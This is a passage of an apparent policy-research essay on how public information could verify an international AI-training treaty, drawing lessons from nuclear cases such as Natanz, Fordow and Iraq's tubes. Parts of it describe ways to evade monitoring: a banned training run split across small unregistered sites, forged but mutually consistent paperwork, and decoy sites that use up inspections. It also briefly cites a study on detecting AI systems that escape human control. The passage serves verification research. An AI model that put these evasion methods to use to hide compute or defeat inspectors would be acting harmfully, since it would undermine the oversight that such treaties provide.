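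The group's later claims were much less reliable. It linked an industrial complex in western Tehran to enrichment, but inspectors who visited three locations there found no sign of nuclear material in their samples. *Exiles and Iran Intel* cites an IAEA official who told Kerr in April 2005 that none of the group's reports since 2002 had led to conclusive evidence. A decade later the group said it had found another secret enrichment site, Lavizan-3. Middle East Eye's *New Iran reactor revelations highlight role of Iranian opposition group* covered the claim sceptically. Researchers soon traced the group's photograph of a shielded door, supposedly at the site, to the website of an Iranian company that sold such doors.

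### From floor space to centrifuges

Albright and Hinderstein also estimated the capacity of Natanz from satellite images. Two underground halls each measured about 190 by 170 metres, which gave a total of more than 60,000 square metres. Allowing roughly one square metre per centrifuge, they arrived at about 50,000 machines. They measured output in separative work units (SWU), a standard measure of enrichment effort, and assumed up to 5 SWU a year for each machine:

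50,000 × 5 = 250,000 SWU a year.

The estimate of the space was good, since Iran later told the IAEA that it planned more than 50,000 centrifuges. But ten years later it had installed only about 15,000 machines of its basic model, each capable of at most about 1 SWU a year. Their combined capacity was therefore at most about 15,000 SWU a year, a seventeenth of the estimate, though still more than the 10,000 SWU that Albright and Hinderstein thought could supply three bombs a year. Estimates of the compute in a data hall can be wrong in the same way, because the hall may hold fewer or less powerful chips than assumed.

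Even after the site's existence was confirmed, the IAEA's board of 35 member states did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 24, 2005, more than three years after the press conference. Gerami and Goldschmidt attribute the difficulty of reaching that finding partly to the lack of an established definition of non-compliance, and also describe political divisions over the war in Iraq.

### Two sites that outsiders could see but did not recognise

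On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israeli and American officials had concluded, largely from photographs Israel had obtained of the interior, that it held a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type. The US government published some of the photographs in April 2008. By then the Institute for Science and International Security had found the building in commercial satellite images, using clues in press reports about the attack.

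An image from September 2003 also showed the building, so anyone could have bought a picture of it four years before the attack. Most analysts would have learned very little from it, because false walls and a flat roof disguised the reactor's shape, and the plant took its cooling water from the river, so it had no cooling towers.

Syria cleared the wreckage within weeks and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and still found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

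Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, was also visible in commercial images before outsiders understood what it was. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, Brannan (2009) found tunnelling there in images from 2004 and 2005, but it looked like one of many military tunnel sites. *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (Global Issues, 2009) reports him saying that Iran's military had hundreds of them. If there were 300, flagging them all to catch Fordow would have produced 299 false alarms.

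Even governments needed years to work out the purpose of Iran's Fordow site. US officials said they had known of it for several years but only in 2009 had high confidence that it was for enrichment (Arms Control Association, *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*). That September, Iran wrote to the IAEA about a new plant. Later that week, the US, French and British leaders went public, a day after giving the agency their evidence (White House, *Statements by President Obama, French President Sarkozy, and British Prime Minister Brown*, 2009). Inspectors visited on October 26 (IAEA, 2009). They found a centrifuge plant with room for about 3,000 machines and no nuclear material yet (World Nuclear News, *Safeguards frustration*).

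Public images were more useful for checking when Iran had started building the plant. Iran said it began in the second half of 2007. UPI (2009) reports that the IAEA replied with commercially available images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The date mattered because Iran had agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, then said in March 2007 that it would no longer do so. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could drop this commitment on its own.

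*Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) placed the start of construction between January 2006 and June 2007. That contradicts the date Iran gave, but construction could still have begun in the last few months of that period, after Iran had renounced the rule. Iran could also say that the earlier digging was for something else. The images gave the IAEA good reason to demand the construction records, but could not replace them.

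### China's silos and the 3,000 warheads

In 2021 private researchers found three Chinese missile silo fields that governments had not announced. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) explains how Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, used a short video from Chinese state media to locate a missile training area. New silos there had inflatable domes over them, partly to hide the work from satellites. The domes gave researchers a distinctive shape to look for, and within a month they had found the three fields, which had room for 320 silos. Work at one field had begun only that spring.

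US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds, and its comments suggested it already knew about them. No treaty required China to declare the silos, and China never confirmed them. Some Chinese commentators said they were wind turbines.

A silo may be empty or hold a missile with more than one warhead. If each missile carried at most three, the 320 silos could contain anywhere from 0 to 960 warheads. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Outsiders had found the silos in 2021, but the evidence for the Pentagon's claim came from US intelligence.

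Korda cites the success of a 2010 estimate by Kristensen and Robert Norris, which put the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads just before the government released the true figure, 5,113. But the United States publishes budgets, treaty data and records under its freedom of information law. China publishes far less, so the US result is little guide to how accurate an estimate of the Chinese stockpile would be.

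A well-publicised 2011 estimate of China's nuclear arsenal was wrong. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, and his students had spent years studying Chinese television footage, military articles, blog posts and satellite images. They documented a tunnel network that Chinese media had reported was about 5,000 kilometres long. Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most outside estimates were around 240.

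The tunnels were real, but their length is poor evidence of how many warheads they hold, since tunnels also protect a small force by letting missiles move around. Critics traced the figure of 3,000 to internet posts going back to 1995. A simple check on materials also counted against it. At 4 kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads would need

3,000 × 4 = 12,000 kilograms,

while outside estimates of China's military plutonium were around 2,000 kilograms, enough for 500. China's highly enriched uranium, estimated at 16,000 kilograms, would have supplied about 640 more at 25 kilograms each. The true number could still have been above 240, but 3,000 required a huge hidden stock of material as well as hidden warheads.

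| Case | Who knew first | Public evidence | Confirmation | What outsiders missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | US intelligence | Exiles' statement, then commercial images | IAEA visit, 2003 | The exiles misdescribed the plant |
| Syrian reactor | Israel and the United States | An archived image from 2003 | Uranium particles in 2008, IAEA assessment in 2011 | Nobody recognised the building before the attack |
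| Fordow | Western intelligence services | Images of tunnels from 2004 onwards | IAEA inspection, 2009 | It looked like a military tunnel |
| Chinese silo fields | Probably US intelligence | State media video, commercial images | US Strategic Command, 2021 | Images did not show how many missiles were inside |
| 3,000 Chinese warheads | Nobody | Tunnel reports, internet posts | None | The tunnels did not support the number |

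Governments probably knew about all four real discoveries before private researchers did, but the researchers gave the public evidence it could check without trusting an intelligence agency. This was especially valuable after the American intelligence errors over Iraq.

### How the IAEA uses public information

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the IAEA combines: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources and information from other governments. The agency's Open Source Information System searches for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and ranks its likely relevance. Analysts then correct the labels and discard what they don't need, which takes each analyst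 between five minutes and an hour a day.

When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it normally asks the state to explain before making an accusation. In 2004, for example, it asked Egypt about uranium work that Egyptian nuclear scientists had described in papers but that did not appear in Egypt's declarations. Egypt acknowledged that it had failed to report some material and experiments, and inspectors visited the sites and took samples. Anyone could have read the papers, but only the IAEA had the confidential declarations to compare them with.

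States that accept the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard agreement, must also declare related research, uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and exports of specialised equipment, which gives the agency more information to compare. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two hours'. Iran had not accepted the protocol in 2002, and the Institute for Science and International Security noted that Iran's existing agreement did not require it to admit inspectors to a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. Neither the exiles' statement nor the satellite image of Natanz therefore proved a breach. The clearer violations that emerged in 2003 concerned unreported uranium and experiments.

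No published figure gives the share of IAEA findings that comes from open sources. Krawec calls open sources supplementary, and they make up only part of one of the agency's three streams of information. The agency also carries out around 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year. Public information is most useful for deciding where to look and what to ask, but accounting for nuclear material depends on measurement.

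Natanz shows what that accounting involves. By November 17, 2008, the IAEA had verified that Iran had fed 9,956 kilograms of uranium gas into its centrifuges and obtained 839 kilograms of low-enriched product. Ignoring the small amount left in the machines, the waste should have weighed 9,117 kilograms. Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235. If the product contained 3.5 per cent, the waste should have contained

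(9,956 × 0.71% − 839 × 3.5%) ÷ 9,117 ≈ 0.45%.

A much lower reading would suggest that Iran had extracted more uranium-235 than it had declared. Satellite images and trade records could not provide that test.

### After the A. Q. Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. His network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In 2004 the IAEA set up a unit to study nuclear trade. It later began asking companies, through their governments, to share suspicious enquiries, including orders they had refused.

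Information about refused orders is useful because customs records don't include them, but outsiders cannot buy it. A buyer refused by one seller may try five others, and only someone who sees all the enquiries will notice the pattern.

Physical samples helped the IAEA test what Iran said about its purchases. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop belonging to Kala-Electric, the front company that the exiles had named, before it let inspectors take samples. The inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had arrived on second-hand equipment. *New Allegations Against Iran* (Prasad and Cirincione, 2004) reports that the exile group alleged in November 2004 that Khan had given Iran a small quantity of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA then obtained centrifuge parts from Pakistan for comparison, and in 2005 it reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation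 for most of the particles.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Iraq tried to buy some 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes in 2001. The CIA concluded they were for centrifuges, citing the strong alloy, the tight specifications, the price and the secrecy of the purchase. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same diameter as a rocket Iraq already made, and their 3.3-millimetre walls were about three times as thick as a good centrifuge rotor needed.

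The mistake was to ask whether the tubes could fit a centrifuge programme without giving enough weight to how well they fitted a rocket programme. Rockets also needed strong metal, and UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for either purpose, so it would have hidden the purchase either way. The alloy and the secrecy were therefore of little use in distinguishing the two explanations, and the tubes' dimensions were much more useful.

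To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst began by thinking the two uses equally likely, then judged that a rocket maker had an 80 per cent chance of ordering tubes of these dimensions and a centrifuge designer only 5 per cent. The odds in favour of rockets would be 80 to 5, or 16 to 1, so the chance that the tubes were for centrifuges would fall from 50 to about 6 per cent.

In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. Inspectors had access to the factory, its drawings and thousands of similar tubes. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. An analyst who finds a Chinese military laboratory buying AI servers should likewise ask what else it might use them for, since weather forecasting and weapons design may need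 the same machines.

### Monitoring without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but none had taken place since March 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with the satellites and other national technical means used to verify compliance.

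Some researchers think satellites could support a new agreement even if neither side admits inspectors. Korda describes a radar method that compares two images of the same place to find ground that has changed. It can show that heavy vehicles may have used a road that looks unchanged in an ordinary photograph. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that each side also agree to open a silo or display a missile when the other's satellite can see it. The 1991 START treaty used a similar arrangement for mobile missiles.

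An open silo shows whether there is a missile inside, but not how many warheads the missile carries. New START inspectors could count them at the base. Without such visits, an agreement might have to limit missiles and launchers instead of warheads. Negotiators narrowed the nuclear test ban in a similar way in 1963, after the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. As Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

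Iran has been a harder test of remote monitoring. Inspectors had verified about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, shortly before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA then lost access to the stock. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published five months after the strikes, found an open tunnel entrance at Esfahan and what looked like barriers against cruise missiles. Images from March 2026 showed new strikes on entrances at Natanz, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Satellites could show tunnel entrances and damage, but not how much uranium was in the tunnels, since all of it would fit in a few dozen containers, each small enough for one person to carry.

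In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues note that governments can share private groups' analysis even with adversaries, but warn that these groups often have little money and may misread complex images. In their view, only the governments that joined an agreement can decide whether another party has complied.

### What an inspector could learn from a used chip

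The nuclear comparison works best for buildings and equipment. Large AI data centres, like enrichment plants, depend on specialised suppliers and take months or years to build. Chips are in some ways easier to control than centrifuges. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, but advanced chips are much harder for a country to make itself.

The nuclear comparison is much weaker once the equipment is running. At Kala-Electric, inspectors found evidence of past enrichment even after Iran had renovated the building, but a chip used for three months to train a prohibited model is physically almost the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Most evidence of the difference is in the owner's job logs, network data and stored files, which the owner can delete. Researchers could find hardware traces in DeepSeek's models only because DeepSeek had released the models.

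An inspector at a data centre also has no material to weigh, whereas at Natanz the uranium that went in had to come out as product or waste. A data centre's chips can perform only so many FLOP in a year, but its owner can attribute any share of that maximum to permitted work or idle time. Electricity records could test a claim that the chips were idle, but they would be much less help in telling permitted work from a banned training run, since both can use a lot of power.

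Late detection may also be harder to remedy for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the rough amount needed for a bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much unirradiated material within about a month. If it detects the loss a little late, the state may still have to turn the uranium into a weapon, and inspectors may still be able to recover it. A trained model can be used immediately and copied easily. Daley argues that discovering a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

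Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to identify from a distance, and biotechnology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. More access would help, but data about how a cluster is used could reveal a company's methods or a government's military work. A state that fears this will offer less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand intrusive inspections. Daley proposes systems that would confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible, but acknowledges that nobody has shown they would work against a hostile state.

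Krawec rates an open-source database for AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating and a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware a low one, because the inventory would require an international body with power over companies. These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce. The order could well be reversed if the tools were ranked by how well they would catch a false declaration.

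The inventory would also be confidential, like declarations to the IAEA. Confidentiality might persuade companies to cooperate, but it would keep outsiders from making the comparison that exposed Megaspeed's accounting gap. One compromise would be to publish each country's total number of chips and give the serial numbers and addresses only to inspectors.

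## Testing the methods on a draft treaty to limit AI training

Nuclear inspectors work from agreements that list what a state must declare. No such agreement is in force for AI, but researchers have drafted some, and one is detailed enough to test open-source methods against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to large training runs. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft's limits are so low that a developer could break them with a site much too small to recognise in a satellite image.

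### What the draft requires

The draft treaty would let developers freely carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The draft would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025.

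The draft also covers chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site open to inspectors. Within 120 days, each party would give a central technical body a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The United States and China would initially make up the executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

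To find undeclared chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers, inspections, national intelligence and open-source intelligence, though they say little about the last. The draft forbids parties from deliberately concealing things from one another's satellites and other national technical means. A government that closed its company register to foreigners or took down purchasing notices would probably not break that rule. The drafters could extend the ban to cover public records, although governments might be reluctant to agree.

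The draft treaty's whistleblower article might give outside investigators some legal protection. It covers researchers and "other persons with material information" as well as employees, and it offers asylum to those who need it.

### The 2026 change to the cluster rule

The original rule measured a cluster only by its computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how a developer could exploit this by spreading one training run across many small sites, each below the registration limit. Each site would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others, which needs much less bandwidth than ordinary training. The draft already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one site would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a network.

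In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory. A cluster now counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site in a distributed run must hold a full copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model, which needs more computation to reach the same quality.

The change matters most for slow chips with a lot of memory. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. The new rule lowers the number of H20s an owner could keep without registering them from about 106 to 13.

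MIRI estimates that under the memory limit, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the true effect could be quite different. More sites would give investigators more leases, deliveries and technicians to notice, but each site would be smaller and easier to overlook.

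### How long a banned run would take

With 100 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take

10^24 ÷ (100 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 289 days.

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and reach half of their peak speed, which makes them about two and a half times as fast. The table shows both estimates and the date by which the drafters want all clusters above each size registered. The last column gives their rating of satellite and aerial images for international checks.

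| H100-equivalents | Days to 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 per second | Days on the drafters' assumptions | Registration target | Usefulness of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 1.2 | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 29 | 12 | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 289 | 117 | Day 100 | Not useful |
| 16 | 1,808 | 731 | Year 2 | Not useful |

The registration targets are all shorter than the time a banned run would take, presumably on purpose, but only by small margins. The draft's deadlines are also inconsistent. The treaty text gives parties 120 days to register every cluster, by which time 100 chips could have finished a banned run, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

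Public investigations have been far slower than this. The New York Times published its Megaspeed findings more than a year after an American official first inspected the company. To help with the first day's work, outsiders would need lists of sites ready before the treaty began. Epoch AI's list of data centres would be a good start for the largest clusters.

Investigators can reliably recognise a site from above once it has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 625 times the registration limit. A site that size could complete the training run in three days, so investigators would have to find it during construction, which took about 20 months at Huawei's Horinger campus. A site with 100 chips would give them nine months to find it, but it would look like any other small commercial building.

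For the smaller sites, purchases are a better lead than buildings. One hundred H100s would cost about $3.75 million at the Larkmoor price, enough to appear in customs data or a purchasing notice. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international checks down to 16 chips. However, they mean tracking that uses the sales records of chipmakers and distributors, most of which outsiders cannot buy.

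A higher limit would make public information much more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need about 79,000 H100s to finish a run of that size within a year, compared with 79 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Satellites can usually detect a site with 79,000 chips.

That advantage might not last. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what one of 10^27 achieves now. They chose a low limit partly for this reason, and they would also ban much of the research that makes training more efficient.

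### One hidden site among 30,000 buildings

The following example uses invented detection and error rates. Suppose investigators know that one of 30,000 buildings contains a hidden cluster. They have a screen, perhaps a program that examines satellite images, which recognises a real cluster 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent buildings. It would flag

29,999 × 1% ≈ 300 innocent buildings.

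The flagged buildings would probably include the real site, but each would have only about a 1 in 330 chance of being it.

Investigators then apply a second screen with the same error rates, such as a check of purchasing records. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it leaves about three innocent buildings. The chance that the real site passes both screens is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. A building that both screens flag therefore has a probability of

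0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 3) ≈ 21%

of being the hidden site, roughly one in five. That would be a good reason to ask questions or send inspectors, but a terrible basis for an accusation.

The number of buildings matters as much as the quality of the screens. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, but a hidden site would not be labelled as a data centre. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes use. He finds that about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. The same two screens would wrongly flag about 94 of them, and each flagged building would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being a hidden site.

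Parshall also gives one of the few measured error rates. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six (0.8 per cent) drew power as steadily as a cluster in constant use would. The sample was not representative, and a national model suggests that such buildings are rarer still. But checking for steady power draw requires data from electricity meters or the local grid, which outsiders usually cannot get. It also cannot detect a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user.

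### How the second screen can fail

Two screens often make the same mistakes. For example, a refrigerated warehouse could be flagged both by a screen for heavy cooling equipment and by one for steady electricity use. If half of the 300 innocent buildings flagged by the first screen were such warehouses, the second screen would still flag about 150 of the 300 instead of three. The chance that a remaining lead was real would then fall from one in five to about one in 190.

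Shared sources can also make an analyst much too confident. A news report, a company database and a researcher's map may all repeat one building permit, and the analyst may count them as three confirmations. It is safer to trace each claim to its original record and count those records instead.

A convincing cover story, supported by false paperwork, can make both screens miss the hidden site. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has one hidden cluster. They apply two independent screens, inspect every remaining lead and find nothing. Their estimate should fall to about 16 per cent, because the two screens together would miss a real site 19 per cent of the time. If there is also an even chance that a cover story would defeat both screens, the estimate should fall only to about 37 per cent.

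### Too few inspections for too many leads

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. At that rate, checking the 300 buildings left by the first screen would take 15 years. Two independent screens would leave three or four, which inspectors could visit within weeks. Public information would be very useful even if it never proved a violation, because it could keep a party from wasting its inspections.

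Parshall expects a much larger workload. In many of his scenarios, authorities would need around 30,000 inspections a year in the United States alone to find part of a hidden network. The American workplace-safety regulator carries out about as many. Only domestic officials could do that many, so a foreign government would have to trust them or watch them work.

A more serious weakness is that a challenge inspection requires consensus on the executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. If other countries could check the evidence for themselves, a veto would at least be more embarrassing.

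Even with full cooperation, the inspection process could take longer than the training run. A party has five days to explain a suspicious site and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council approves a visit. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish the run before the explanation is due.

A false alarm could also have severe consequences. As a last resort, the draft lets a party respond to "credible evidence" of a serious violation with sabotage or a military strike on the chips, but it does not specify how strong the evidence must be. A lead with a one-in-five chance of being real should fall far short of this standard, and stating that in the treaty would make it safer.

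### Where researchers rank public information

No major proposal for verifying AI agreements relies mainly on open sources. Baker and colleagues include satellite images and open-source information among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They still see some value in these methods because they can make evasion harder. For example, a party that hides a site from satellites may need specialist contractors, and one of the contractors' employees might reveal it. Public information about unexplained economic or military advances might also reveal that a party was using a banned model, but perhaps only after the harm was done.

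*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that satellites and intelligence can show the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in compute and power, but are of limited use for checking what the computers are doing. In its view, states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. That would involve installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked.

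In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Chips come from a few suppliers, while hidden sites may be hard to detect and distributed training can make many small sites work as one. They would also monitor known data centres but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

Experience with export controls mostly supports them. Customs records revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, while public searches for AI data centres have mainly found sites that somebody had already mentioned. But tracking new chips would not recover those already lost. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip were tracked, the parties would need to search for hidden chips only once,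 when the agreement began. However, one search would be enough only if monitored sites never lost any chips, and the replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest that an owner might conceal such a loss for months.

Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published their own proposals in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on November 24, 2026. They want to turn broad goals into specific claims that the two countries can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity. Their summary does not list public information as a separate category. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, something open-source investigators have rarely tried to do.

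These groups are less independent than their separate reports suggest. Aaron Scher helped write the draft treaty, the chip-tracking report and the Harack report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both Harack and Baker. A separate group, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), reached a similar view in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control. They interviewed 14 experts, including open-source investigators, and concluded that public information is "complementary, not primary". Much of the most useful evidence, such as network traffic and company logs, is private.

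Countries outside the executive council have more reason to value public information. Under the draft, only the United States and China are guaranteed all of the technical body's information. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the two rivals to watch each other. That might work while they distrust each other, but not if they privately agreed to overlook each other's violations. In that case, Brazil or India might have little evidence except trade data, company records and purchased images.

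### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering checks

One informal proposal would adapt the methods banks use against money laundering. A bank compares a customer's payments, business and owners, and looks for combinations that make little sense. The equivalent for AI would link company registers with server imports, building permits, electricity connections, job advertisements, satellite images and water use. A new company with no customers, or a permit for a large power supply, might attract little attention on its own. If the same director was behind both, and servers then arrived at the address, an analyst would have reason to look more closely.

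Reporters investigated Megaspeed this way, but a permanent system would search for such links before anybody had named a suspect. It would be most useful for finding connections that a person working on one country or one type of record would miss.

The comparison with banks is limited because banks must identify their customers, can see the payments and have a legal duty to report suspicious ones. None of this applies to outside researchers. The treaty could partly fill this gap. For example, if the technical body compared declared chip transfers with customs records, it could ask about any shipment that no party had declared.

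### Faster searches and cheaper forgeries

Some AI-assisted searching already works. Joshua Clymer's classifier can pick out large data centres in satellite images, and the IAEA's software sorts news and scientific papers for its analysts. Ukrainian developers have connected AI models to their country's public purchasing site, hoping to estimate how much compute the country has. None of these examples shows how well AI would find deliberately hidden violations.

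The clearest benefit is speed. If an analyst needs a day to check each of the 300 flagged buildings, a team of ten would take 30 working days, but a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 29 days. A tool that reduced each check to an hour or two would let the team finish in about a week. But if investigators used the saved time to screen ten times as many buildings with the same error rates, they would get ten times as many false alarms. Using the same AI model for both screens would also help little, because it might make the same mistake twice.

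The evidence on forgery is less direct. Baker and colleagues warn that organisations could forge the financial documents used in an audit. Smugglers have allegedly used false leases, altered labels and a fake customer website, but none of these is known to have required AI. Forging a single document was already easy, but AI should make it much easier to produce a large set of documents that agree with one another, including emails, invoices and a company history. Investigators have often treated such consistency as a sign that a story is true.

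Forgers could also target innocent parties. If someone invented 20 plausible hidden sites, visiting them all would use up a country's inspections for the year.

AI is much less useful to a forger for changing records that somebody else already holds. A company can invent an invoice, but it cannot easily alter the seller's accounts, the bank's payment history or the customs entry in another country. Investigators should therefore get satellite images directly from the supplier, compare both countries' trade figures and give little weight to documents that only the suspect could have produced.

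AI might also help compare public evidence with confidential declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors that could examine sensitive records and then have their memory erased. Such an auditor could check a purchased customs record against a party's secret register and report only whether they matched. Both sides would first have to trust the auditor, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.
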